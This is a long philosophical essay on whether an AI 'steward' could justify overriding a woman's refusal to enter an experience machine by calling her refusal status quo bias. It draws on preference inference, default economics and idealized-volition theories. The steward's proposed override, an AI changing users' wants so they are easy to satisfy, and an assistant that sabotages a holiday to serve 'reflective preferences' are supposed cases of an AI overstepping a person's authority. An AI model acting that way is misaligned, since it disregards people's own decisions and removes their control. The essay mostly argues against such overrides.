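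### A small chance that reality matters

Cases like the businessman's compare two equally happy lives. They therefore face the freebie problem that Weijers and Nicholls raise, which is that anyone who isn't certain that hedonism is true should choose the real life to be safe.

A simple inequality shows how far this reasoning goes. Let *p* be the chance that contact with reality is good for people in itself, *r* the amount it would then add to Ana's life, and *h* the amount that the extra happiness in the machine would add. If she wants the highest expected wellbeing, she should choose reality when:

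*p* × *r* > *h*

When the two lives are equally happy, *h* is zero and any chance at all is enough. When the machine is happier, a small chance may not be. If Ana is 95 percent sure that only happiness matters, reality would have to be worth more than 20 times as much as the extra happiness. Her steward expects the simulated life to be much happier, so uncertainty alone does not vindicate her refusal. It would vindicate her if the steward could make her just as happy outside the machine, and it gives the steward a reason to look for ways of doing so. (The inequality also assumes that happiness and reality can go on one scale, which people who disagree about wellbeing may not accept.)

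The same reasoning makes comparisons of equally happy lives poor evidence that reality matters. Eden Lin proposed such a comparison in 2016 to get around status quo bias. Two people have identical experiences throughout their lives, but one of them is in a machine, and Lin judges that the person outside it has the better life. Weijers and Nicholls think this comparison has the freebie problem too. They would rather have people rate two lives unlike their own from 1 to 10, a very happy one spent entirely in a machine and a slightly happy one spent in reality. If most people did not rate the machine life higher, that would count against hedonism.

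In *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, Stevenson (2018) makes the related complaint that people who answer the surveys are calculating whether a trade is worth making, not reporting what they find valuable. He also objects that participants had only two options and could not say that they did not know. If he is right, we cannot infer a theory of wellbeing directly from either a refusal or an acceptance. Ana could value both happiness and reality and still think this particular trade is a bad one.

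### The reversal tests

Bostrom and Ord designed two tests to distinguish a reasonable preference for the status quo from a biased one. Their example is a safe treatment that would raise human intelligence. In the reversal test, someone who thinks this would have bad consequences overall has to say whether lowering intelligence would also be bad. If she says yes, she is claiming that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Most points on a scale are not local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one. She therefore needs to explain why it is, and if she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

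There can be good reasons to prefer the status quo. Evolution has probably given the human heart about the right size for the body. The United States might reasonably keep its customary units because switching to the metric system would cost so much. A change may also risk large losses for small gains.

To apply the test to Ana, the steward needs a quantity that can go up or down, such as the time she spends in films, games and other invented worlds. The share of her life that she spends in a simulation would not work, because it is already zero, and zero would be the optimum if simulation is bad for her, so there is no coincidence to explain. If she would like to spend less time in invented worlds, she passes the test, because she does not think the present amount is ideal. Bostrom and Ord say something similar about Michael Sandel, who opposes the genetic enhancement of children. He seems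 to think parents should have less influence over their children than they have now, so his view may pass.

If Ana thinks that both more and less time in invented worlds would be worse, she needs to explain why her current amount is best. But a lifetime in a tank is a much larger change than a few more films. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they recognize, and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof.

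The double reversal test uses a two-stage story to account for the drawbacks and risks of change. A poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate, and it seems clear that people should take it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. If it would be absurd for people to damage their brains to stay at the old level, there is a strong initial case that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

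For Ana, the quantity could be her happiness. Suppose an illness makes ordinary life much less enjoyable, and a few hours a day in a simulation would restore her usual level of happiness. She accepts, and years later the illness clears up. If she keeps using the simulation, she will be happier than she has ever been. If she would keep using it, she has some reason to think it would have been good for her before she fell ill.

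But it would also not be absurd for Ana to give up the simulation. She would get back several hours a day with real people, whereas people who poisoned themselves again would gain nothing. She may have accepted the simulation only as a medicine. If she did want to keep it, that might be because she had grown attached to the life inside. Bostrom and Ord think that getting used to a treatment is unlikely to matter much in the case of intelligence, but it could matter far more for a simulation full of familiar companions. Even a clear result would apply only to a few hours a day of simulation that she could end at any time, while the steward is offering a permanent life that she would not know was simulated.

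Both tests differ from the reversed scenario in the surveys, although Weijers presents his reversed scenario as an application of Bostrom and Ord's idea. The *Reversal test* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, distinguishes the two methods. Bostrom and Ord ask about a change in the opposite direction, whereas the reversed scenario keeps the same two options and swaps which one the person already has.

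### Reasons to keep what already exists

Ana could also answer the reversal test by defending her attachment to the life she has. The philosopher G. A. Cohen held that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something of equal or greater value. Nebel illustrates this with the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. The new children do not make it a good thing that he lost the first ones. Someone who thought they did would care only about the amount of value in the world, not about the particular people who had it.

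Ana's friendships and her half-written novel could give her reasons of this kind, which would exist only because this is the life she has. If she had been living a different life, she would have had such reasons to keep that one instead. She might therefore lose her preference on learning that this life was not the status quo, which Nebel treats as the sign of status quo bias, and still be reasonable. Nebel accepts this, since he uses "bias" for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, and argues that the tendency is sometimes fully rational. If he is right, the second step of the steward's argument is doubtful, because Ana's attachment to her present life would be a response to something that really does make it worth keeping.

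*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog essay, replies that Cohen's principle is a direct theoretical embodiment of the status quo bias it is supposed to excuse, though the essay also calls the principle extremely intuitive. This is another debunking argument. People may well find the principle attractive because of a bias, which would make its attractiveness weak evidence for it but would not make it false. The essay also assumes that wanting to keep the status quo is irrational, which Cohen and Nebel dispute.

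A more practical worry is how much weight the principle should have. Nebel says that other reasons can outweigh it, and warns that people may use it to rationalize the status quo. The principle does not support preserving injustice or harm. It gives Ana a reason to stay, but does not show that this reason outweighs a great deal of extra happiness. It would also give someone who had always lived in the machine a reason to remain there, if her simulated life contained things of value.

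Janhonen offers a different defense in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, arguing that inclinations such as status quo bias probably have some lasting adaptive value. This helps Ana less because, as Bostrom and Ord point out, evolution favors traits that spread genes, and those traits don't always make people's lives go well.

### The refusal as a preference and as a decision

Even if Ana's refusal were worthless as evidence, she would still want to stay. The steward can justify ignoring that desire only if, as it claims, a preference caused by bias does not count toward her wellbeing.

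A debunking argument cannot supply that claim, because it works only if there is a truth that our intuitions could get wrong. Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking therefore presupposes objectivism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. If what is valuable depends instead on what people ultimately care about, there is no independent fact for their deepest concerns to get wrong. On that view, status quo bias could shape what Ana ultimately cares about without making those concerns mistaken. She could still be wrong about ordinary facts, such as how much she would miss her old life, and the steward could correct her about those.

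A utilitarian could try to rescue the steward's argument from Kahane's objection about pleasure by adopting a desire theory of wellbeing, which leaves no independent truth about wellbeing for evolution to have missed. But on that theory, frustrating Ana's wish to stay is itself bad for her.

The steward might answer that only rational preferences count. Nebel considers two ways to argue that status quo bias is irrational within a theory based entirely on preferences. The first is that the bias would disappear if people were fully informed. But experiments have found it in participants who seem to have all the relevant information, and stipulating that ideal people would be free of it assumes the answer. The second is that the bias is arbitrary. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, with no cost or confusion. Insisting on the left would seem arbitrary,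 but he thinks this is because nothing about driving on the left makes it worth preferring for its own sake, an explanation that is unavailable if all reasons come from preferences.

Dale Dorsey has proposed a principle that would do what the steward wants. He holds that whether one life is better for a person than another cannot depend on which is more likely to happen. In his example, Erin wants to be a great dancer, fails, and teaches herself to prefer the life of a painter. Dorsey thinks her new preference does not make painting better for her, because she formed it to fit what she could get. If Ana prefers her present life only because it is hers, her preference would not make that life better for her either.

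Nebel replies that the principle rules out too much. Switching to the metric system might be bad for the United States because the country already uses other units. He also doubts that people should set aside their attitudes when they judge what would be good for them. He would rather be a decent philosopher than a great basketball player, and does not see why he should ignore his love of philosophy when comparing the two. Ana can say the same about her novel, but her reply is weaker if the machine would let her keep her love of writing and give her the experience of writing better books.

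Finally, the steward needs permission to act, and the cause of a refusal matters least here. Suppose a man became a teacher only because his mother was one. Someone who proved this would undercut his belief that teaching is the best career for him, and might even be right that he would be happier as an accountant, but would still have no right to resign on his behalf. Bostrom and Ord similarly limit their tests to judging whether a change would have good consequences, and leave open whether there are moral limits on bringing it about.

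## Whether behavior can show that a preference is a mistake

The steward's argument starts from the claim that Ana refuses because of status quo bias. Surveys of other people can't establish this, but the steward lives alongside her and could watch her for years. Suppose it knew what she would do in every possible situation, including how she would answer any question. It still couldn't tell from her behavior alone whether her refusal was a mistake, because the same behavior can come from many combinations of what she wants and how well she pursues it.

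### Wants and planning

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what someone wants from what they do. A program might watch skilled drivers and look for the goals that best explain their driving. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes researchers who credit these methods with great success in predicting trajectories and guiding self-driving cars. Most of the methods assume that a person takes the best action for her goals, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, and these methods can treat a repeated mistake as a goal.

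Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a program could infer if it assumed nothing about how rational the person is. They describe a person with three terms. Her policy is what she does in each situation. Her reward function assigns a number to every action in every situation, according to how much she wants it. Her planner is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, so it contains all her rationality and all her biases:

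planner applied to reward function = policy

To make the task as easy as possible, they suppose that the program already has the exact policy. It then has to infer the planner and the reward function, which is like having to name two numbers when you know only that they add up to 12. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, because a planner could produce the same policy whatever the reward function was. Ana's behavior therefore can't rule out any account of what she wants.

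Some of the accounts that fit her behavior perfectly are absurd:

- Ana wants nothing, and she would behave in the same way whatever she wanted.
- Ana is perfectly rational. In each situation, she gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for doing anything else.
- Ana is perfectly irrational. She gets −1 for doing what she does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the worst action available.

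Two sensible accounts fit Ana's behavior equally well. She may value the life she has and be right to refuse, or the simulated life may suit her better by her own standards, with status quo bias holding her back. Watching her for longer would not help, since the steward already knows everything she would do. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result showing that, whatever the steward does, some reward function consistent with all of Ana's behavior makes the steward's regret (the value it loses by not acting in the best way) at least half the worst possible regret.

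### Why the simplest account may be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any program that describes a planner and reward function for Ana also gives her policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces that policy. Such a program therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Each of the three absurd accounts needs only her policy and a few extra lines of code, so all three are among the simplest accounts possible.

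A sensible account is probably much longer, because it has to specify where Ana goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of human planning would have to get details like this right. It would also have to specify what counts as rational, and judgments about that vary between cultures and even between answers from the same person. This part of their argument is a conjecture, which they support partly by noting that nobody has yet found a simple theory of human rationality.

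A related result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Take any account of Ana and reverse both parts, so that she wants the opposite of what the account says and pursues it in the opposite way. The two reversals cancel out. The new account predicts the same behavior and is about as simple as the old one, so simplicity can't even tell the steward whether Ana likes her life or hates it. (All of this assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could contrive a language in which their favorite account was the shortest.)

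### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behavior. These assumptions are called normative because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, people might assume that others usually dislike pain, or that someone who calmly makes the same choice many times probably means it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

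So even given the result, some accounts of Ana are more believable than others. Ordinary assumptions are enough to dismiss the three absurd ones, but they help less with the two sensible ones, because thoughtful people disagree about whether attachment to one's present life is an error. If the steward's builders assumed that it was, they would have decided Ana's case before the steward had observed anything about her.

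The steward might learn more by looking inside Ana's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls against an opponent, Bob, who is betting very confidently. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head might see whether she was using the cards or Bob's manner, if they knew what each part of the procedure represented. Working that out for a human brain is itself a hard problem. A scan might one day show that Ana refuses because she dreads losing her present life, but whether that dread is a mistake would remain a separate question.

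A system that acts on a wrong assumption could do a lot of damage. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI system overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own behavior serves that reward function badly. Overriding in this sense differs from acting against a stated refusal. Because their definition has no neutral starting point, a system that leaves a person to her biases also overrides her. If the steward assumed that Ana really wants the machine, it would count honoring her refusal as an override. They conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her, and they acknowledge that their framework does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

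The same appendix describes a second danger. If a system can change what a person seems to want, and assigns even a small probability to her new wants being genuine, its best option by its own estimate may be to give her wants that are very easy to satisfy. A machine that leaves its user contented and unaware of what she has lost does something similar.

### Learning people's biases

Since then, researchers have tried to learn people's biases along with their preferences, and they make progress by making assumptions about how people plan. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models biases in what people pay attention to. Standard methods would treat the resulting behavior as optimal apart from noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to learn how people fall short assumed that people's way of acting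 doesn't change, and it studies people who are still learning. If a person's mistakes fade as she gains experience, her later choices are a better guide to what she wants. But Ana makes her choice only once, so she is unlikely to get better at it with practice.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, deal with a bias that does not fade. Their simulated user faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. She forms beliefs about each machine from the wins and losses she thinks she has seen, and an observer sees only which machines she plays. In the simplest version, her bias is a fixed tendency to misperceive results. If a machine pays out half the time and she mistakes half of her losses for wins, it will seem to her to pay out at this rate:

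0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.75

An unbiased user whose machine really pays out 75 percent of the time would have the same experiences. If the same holds for every machine and the two users start with the same beliefs, their choices follow the same pattern, however long the observer watches. In simulations, several methods of telling them apart did no better than chance.

Biechy and colleagues had more success with confirmation bias. In their model, the more certain a user is that a machine is good, the more likely this bias makes her to see a loss as a win. She can keep playing a bad machine forever. The observer can detect the bias by forcing a machine she favors to lose repeatedly, since an unbiased user will give up on it and a biased one will keep playing. About 16 forced losses in a row were enough to distinguish the two kinds of user fairly reliably. The same test can fail for the fixed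 bias, and nobody has shown whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias.

These were simulations, not experiments on people. Biechy and colleagues do not recommend the test for real use, since sixteen failures in a row would drive most users away, and they say designers should never fabricate outcomes. They also note that identifying a bias does not show that correcting it would make the user better off.

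Their method works because a slot machine has a real payout rate and their model includes the assumption that the user wants payouts. Under that assumption, someone who keeps playing a machine that never pays is clearly mistaken. The steward might be able to check some of Ana's reasons in a similar way. If she refuses because she expects the simulation machine to break down, the steward can look for evidence about breakdowns. But if she refuses because she wants to keep the life she has, there is nothing comparable to a payout rate that could show she is wrong.

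### Ana's refusal in numbers

The reversed scenario is also a kind of intervention, since it changes only which life a person already has. For example, suppose the simulated life is worth 10 to Ana and her real life is worth 7, but she has a reluctance of 5 to leave whichever life she is living. She refuses to enter the machine, because 10 − 5 is less than 7. If she were already inside, she would refuse to leave, because 7 − 5 is less than 10.

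Ben has no such reluctance, but he values reality itself at 4, which raises the value of his real life to 11. Like Ana, he refuses to enter the machine, but if he were already inside, he would choose to leave, so the reversed scenario distinguishes him from her.

Now add Carla, who values reality as much as Ben does and is as reluctant to change lives as Ana is:

| | Real life | Simulated life | Reluctance | Choice in reality | Choice in the machine |
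|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 10 | 5 | Stays (7 against 5) | Stays (10 against 2) |
| Ben | 11 | 10 | 0 | Stays (11 against 10) | Leaves (11 against 10) |
| Carla | 11 | 10 | 5 | Stays (11 against 5) | Stays (10 against 6) |

Carla makes the same choices as Ana but thinks the real life is better. Staying put in both versions shows only that a person's reluctance to move is at least as large as the difference in value she sees between the two lives. It doesn't show which life she values more. If the steward moved everyone who stayed put in both versions, it would move Carla into a life she values less, even without counting her reluctance to move.

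A choice without a status quo would distinguish the two women, since Ana would pick the machine and Carla would pick reality. Weijers's neutral version attempted this, but it asked people about Boris rather than about themselves. Ana already has a life, so she can only imagine choosing without one. The steward would have to rely on her answer to a hypothetical question or on its own forecast for the figures of 10 and 7.

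### How much of the reluctance counts

Even if the steward had all three of Ana's numbers right, it would not know whether her reluctance of 5 was an error or something she cares about. Economists face the same problem with defaults, such as the pension contribution an employee makes unless she chooses another. Many people stick with the default, and Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, describe them as acting as if leaving it had a cost. They call this an "as-if" cost because switching may not actually make these people worse off.

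Let *p* be the share of this cost that is a real loss to the person. If the steward moved Ana into the machine, her welfare would change by:

(10 − 5*p*) − 7 = 3 − 5*p*

She gains 3 if her reluctance is entirely an error (*p* = 0) and loses 2 if it is entirely a real loss (*p* = 1). She gains only if *p* is below 0.6.

That threshold is the difference between the two lives divided by the reluctance, or 3 ÷ 5, so it falls as the reluctance grows. If Ana's reluctance were 15, moving her would make her worse off unless *p* was below 0.2. So the more attached a person is to her present life, the surer the steward needs to be that the attachment is a mistake.

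Goldin and Reck argue that choices can reveal how much people value the options and how large the as-if cost is, but not what share of it is real. They find it hard to imagine a convincing test that would measure the share. Their model allows for several explanations of why people keep a default, and each implies a different value:

- If people sensibly avoid the effort of choosing, the whole cost is real and *p* is 1.
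- If they overestimate the effort, *p* is somewhere between 0 and 1.
- If they never think about the choice at all, *p* is 0.
- If they dislike giving up what they feel they own, economists disagree about *p*.

Goldin and Reck set the share at 0 for status quo bias because the word "bias" suggests this. This is fair as a definition, but it means that the steward must show that Ana's reluctance doesn't count before calling it a bias. If Cohen and Nebel are right that people can have good reasons to keep what they already have, at least part of her reluctance counts.

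The share also depends on what wellbeing is. Suppose the steward moves Ana while she sleeps and she never finds out. She would feel no distress, so a hedonist should put *p* at 0 whatever caused her reluctance. On a desire theory, the move frustrates her desire to keep her current life, so *p* could be 1 even if a bias produced that desire. Better data about Ana would not settle which theory is right.

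If the steward averaged over its uncertainty about *p*, its decision would depend on a spread of probabilities that no evidence supports and on small differences in the forecast. Treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives an average of 0.5. Ana's expected gain would then be 3 − 2.5, or 0.5, and a system that only maximized expected welfare would move her. But if the simulated life were worth 9 to her instead of 10, the same calculation would give an expected loss of 0.5. It would also leave out any right she has to decide for herself.

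The ambiguity also affects pension policy. Goldin and Reck studied a firm's retirement plan, assuming that employees who actively choose a contribution choose well. If less than 8 percent of the as-if cost was real, about $160 for the median employee, the best policy was to get everyone to make an active choice. Above that level, the best policy was the default that the fewest employees would reject. They also prove that forcing a choice is the best possible policy if the real share is low enough and the worst if it is high enough. Reck and Seibold (2026) find a similar problem in German workers' retirement decisions. Which effects count toward welfare depends on whether the pull of a reference point, such as the normal retirement age, is a bias.

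### Purified preferences

Many economists would say that the steward should serve the preferences Ana would have if nothing had distorted her reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach preference purification in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They identify it in several proposals for helping people make better choices by their own standards. They also quote the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who lists status quo bias among the flaws that make preferences a poor guide to welfare.

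They object that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and assumes that removing the shell would reveal the agent's consistent preferences. But nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. In their example, an experiment with coffee mugs, students who already had a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. It is hard to see why being given a mug should double its value, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

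Infante and colleagues also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man named Joe. Joe is more likely to choose cream cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter. Nothing in SuperReasoner's description rules out the same effect on him. He could know everything about the cake and still find it more tempting when it is in front of him. Similarly, a perfectly informed and intelligent Ana might still want to keep whatever life she had.

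They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, a customer who pays more for the same amount has made a mistake, because everyone agrees that paying less is better. The steward could correct Ana just as confidently if she had misread the terms of its offer. But her reluctance to give up her life is more like the students' reluctance to give up their mugs.

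Defenders of purification don't need to assume the inner agent exists. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, bases the idea on structural rationality, which requires a person's preferences to be coherent but doesn't require her to reason in any particular way. On this view, the purified preferences are the ones she ought to have, even if they don't already exist somewhere inside her.

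In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) grants that people ought to have consistent preferences but denies that economists can infer from this what anyone's consistent preferences would be. Someone might choose a small flat near work one day and a large flat near the countryside the next. Rationality may require her to settle on one, but her existing attitudes may not favor either. Until she settles, there may be no fact about which flat is better for her by her own standards, and anyone who picks one for her adds a value of their own. Thoma notes that Beck answers this by appealing to further reasons, such as health, and replies that welfare then no longer reflects only what the person herself wants.

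If Ana's preferences are unsettled in this way, she could become consistent by choosing the simulated life in both scenarios or the real one in both. A steward that used her inconsistency to justify the simulated life would be making that choice for her. Thoma's argument doesn't apply if Ana's deeper values clearly favor one life and her choice misrepresents them, as in the first set of numbers. But her choices in the two scenarios don't show whether those numbers describe her.

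Thoma writes that economists could respond by openly bringing in values beyond what the person herself wants, or by using an approach that the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel set out in 2009. Bernheim and Rangel separate the options from the conditions in which a person chooses, such as where the cake stands on the counter. As Infante and colleagues explain, one option counts as better for her only if she picks it whatever the conditions. If her choice changes with the conditions, the approach does not rank the options. However, Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard choices she made when she could not pay attention or process information properly.

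If we treat the status quo as a condition, Ben is better off in reality, because he chooses it in both scenarios. The method gives no ranking for Ana or Carla. The steward could get one by discarding the choices that favor reality, but without evidence that something impaired Ana's thinking when she made them, it has no grounds for saying that the machine would be better for her.

Treating the status quo as a mere condition is also a normative assumption. Thoma points out that what looks like context is sometimes part of what a person is choosing, as when a restaurant's decor changes the experience of eating there. Ana may be choosing between keeping her life and abandoning it, in which case her two answers are consistent because she would keep her life both times.

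### Axioms instead of choices

If people's choices are an unreliable guide, perhaps AI systems should not learn from them. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue against training AI systems on observed human behavior before release, which is how developers commonly fit language models to human preferences. They favor what they call prescriptive alignment, in which developers state the principles a system should follow, for example in a written constitution for a language model.

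Their case is partly statistical. The people who provide the data may differ from the people the system will serve, and the questions may not measure what researchers care about. Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce these errors. This is a fair warning to the steward, since much of its evidence about people like Ana comes from students answering hypothetical questions, and surveying more students would not make that evidence apply to her.

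Rodemann and colleagues also argue that people are reasonably good at stating rational principles but rather bad at following them. Ana might agree that she should judge two lives on their merits, then refuse the machine because she is already living one of them. An AI system that copied her choices would copy any bias in them, whereas a system built on the principle would not.

But someone has to choose the principle. A rule that the status quo never matters would set *p* at 0, and a rule that people's existing attachments always matter would set it at 1. A weaker rule, that Ana's answer should not depend on which life she already has, would require her to be consistent but would not determine which life she should choose. Thoma identifies this gap in purification. Stating the rule openly at least lets people see it and argue about it, whereas a system that learns from behavior may contain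 the same assumption without anyone noticing.

People are not always good at choosing principles either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of a well-known puzzle about gambles. Many people's choices in the puzzle break a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If the steward asked Ana which principle it should apply to her, her answer might depend on how it presented the arguments.

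## Serving the preferences people would have on reflection

Ana's choices don't reveal whether her refusal is a mistake, and anyone who picks a principle for her brings in their own values. The steward could instead ask what Ana would want if she knew more and reasoned better. Philosophers call these her idealized preferences. The idea is attractive because it starts from what Ana cares about without taking her first answer as final. But there are many ways to improve someone's knowledge and reasoning, and whether Ana would still refuse depends on which one the steward chooses.

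### Exposure to the facts

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing whether a desire is rational by having the person repeatedly and vividly call relevant facts to mind, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. He counts a desire as irrational if it would fade in the face of "clear and repeated judgments about established facts" (quoted in Murphy 1999). Loeb (1995) quotes a shorter description, "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic".

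This process changes what a person knows and how clearly she has it in mind, but nobody tells her what to value. Her own psychology determines which desires fade. Suppose a woman's parents punished her for playing, and she grew up unable to relax. If she kept reminding herself that nobody will punish her now, her aversion to play might weaken. Brandt would then call the aversion irrational.

Ana could take the same test. Every morning for a year, she could picture the simulated life as accurately as possible and remind herself that people tend to prefer the life they already have. She would also have to remind herself that her sister would lose her. If her wish to stay faded, it would fail Brandt's test. But it might last, as a mother's love can. A mother may know that if she had conceived a month later, she would have had a different child and loved that one just as much, and she can think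 about this every day without loving her actual child any less.

One objection to Brandt is that almost any learned desire might conceivably weaken under enough repetition, so almost all of them would count as irrational. He answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repetition would actually diminish it. Adrian Piper replies in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that this is no distinction, because what "would actually" happen is still hypothetical. Brandt can fairly insist that there is a fact about how Ana would respond, even if nobody has checked. But the steward would have to predict her response or ask her to go through the exercise.

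### A fully informed adviser

Loeb quotes a definition that the American philosopher Peter Railton gave in 1986. A person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he had full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances and made no errors in thinking or in choosing means to his ends. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes a passage in which Railton distinguishes A, the actual person, from A+, the same person with complete knowledge and unlimited powers of imagination. A+ says what he would want A to want in A's actual circumstances.

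Railton has A+ give advice because a fully informed person has different needs. Ana+ already knows everything, so she has no use for lessons or second opinions, but she could still want both for Ana. Treating Ana+'s needs as Ana's would be an example of the conditional fallacy.

Railton's definition gives the person more information and better reasoning but does not directly change her basic concerns. If Ana refuses because she overestimates how frightening the move would be, Ana+ will not make that mistake. If Ana cares about this life because it is hers, she has made no factual error and no mistake about means, so Ana+ may well care about it too. The steward could reply that status quo bias is a cognitive error, which Railton's definition would remove, but that reply assumes Ana's attachment is an error, which is what the steward was trying to find out.

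Ana+ might also want things for Ana that have nothing to do with Ana's own good. Rosati (1995) notes that accounts like Railton's need refining because not everything a fully informed person would want herself to want is part of her wellbeing. Ana+ might tell Ana to stay out of the machine for her sister's sake, even if Ana would be better off in it. The steward would then have to decide whether to follow all of Ana+'s advice or only the part about Ana's wellbeing.

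### The person she wishes she were

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed idealized preferences as a goal for a very powerful AI system. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, box A, from his "volition", box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Harder cases require an AI system to predict what someone would think after learning a great deal, reflecting for a year or growing up for another fifty years.

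Coherent extrapolated volition is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. An AI following it acts where the resulting wishes agree. The proposal goes further than Brandt's or Railton's account because it can change people's desires toward their ideals. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

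The implication for Ana depends on how she feels about her own attachment. If she wishes she were more adventurous and thinks familiar things have held her back, the extrapolated Ana might accept the offer. But if she is proud of standing by the people and projects she already has, her ideals would support the refusal.

Regret is a less useful guide here than in the case of the boxes. We say that Fred really wants box B partly because he would regret choosing A. But Ana would not regret entering the machine, since she would not remember doing so, and if she stayed out, she might well be glad of it.

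Yudkowsky's proposal is also about humankind as a whole. He wants the first system to work out what people would want to replace it with, and he hopes the result would be a few background rules that leave the details of individual lives alone. He considers and rejects starting from each person's separate volition, because the programmers would have to settle permanently how those volitions interact. So his essay does not directly recommend a steward that acts on the extrapolated volition of one woman.

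Some of his remarks do bear on her case. He calls a volition "short distance" if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, and "medium distance" if she would need long education and argument first. At long distance, her present self could not understand it at all. He thinks that distance should weaken the case for doing something to people much faster than it weakens a warning against doing something. Putting Ana in the machine is a very specific thing to do to her, so it would need a highly reliable prediction. (Later in the essay he reclassifies these rules as ideas for a good future society, which the first system might not include.)

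Yudkowsky thinks people should treat one another's informed refusals as final. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should not claim to be acting on his behalf. Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to powerful AI. He imagines a genie that warns Fred about a deadly wish and then grants it because Fred orders it to stop arguing, and he sees little moral difference between this and shooting Fred. But Fred is demanding something that will kill him, whereas Ana is asking to stay in a reasonably good life, so an AI system could refuse Fred's wish and still leave Ana alone.

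### How the specification changes the answer

Suppose again that the simulated life is worth 10 to Ana, her real life is worth 7, and she has a reluctance of 5 to leave whichever life she is living. The idealized Ana will accept the offer only if less than 3 of the 5 points survive the idealization. The table gives four invented possibilities, all for the same woman:

| What the idealization does | Reluctance left | Idealized choice |
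|---|---|---|
| Corrects false beliefs behind 1 point of her reluctance | 4 | Stays (7 against 6) |
| Corrects false beliefs behind 4 points of it | 1 | Moves (9 against 7) |
| Removes all sensitivity to which life is already hers | 0 | Moves (10 against 7) |
| Keeps the attachments she wants to have, which are all of them | 5 | Stays (7 against 5) |

In the first two rows, the steward could in principle find the answer by learning which of Ana's beliefs are false. In the third row, the steward has assumed that the status quo should not matter to her. That assumption belongs in a definition of "better reasoning" only if caring about the status quo is bad reasoning.

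Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that idealization is ill suited to providing a single authoritative standard of value. People can trust the results of different processes, or the attitudes of different hypothetical selves, to different degrees, and in choosing among them they partly decide who to be. If he is right, a steward that picks an idealization for Ana makes part of that decision for her.

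*The self-unalignment problem* describes a user who asks an AI assistant to suggest a nice holiday destination for a couple. The assistant simulates years of the user's inner dialogue, concludes that the user secretly wants to break up, and books a horrible place to cause a fight. It ruins the holiday to satisfy what it takes to be the user's reflective preferences. According to the essay, coherent extrapolated volition is aimed at the right problem but is still far from a definition engineers could use.

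Ana could choose the idealization herself, but if she chooses now, any bias she has may affect the choice, and if an idealized Ana chooses, someone must already have decided how to idealize her. Yudkowsky proposes starting with improvements that are easier to define, such as more knowledge and faster thinking, and then asking the improved person which further changes she would want. This is a good way to reduce the builders' influence, but it does not eliminate it. He accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final standards, each acceptable by its own criteria.

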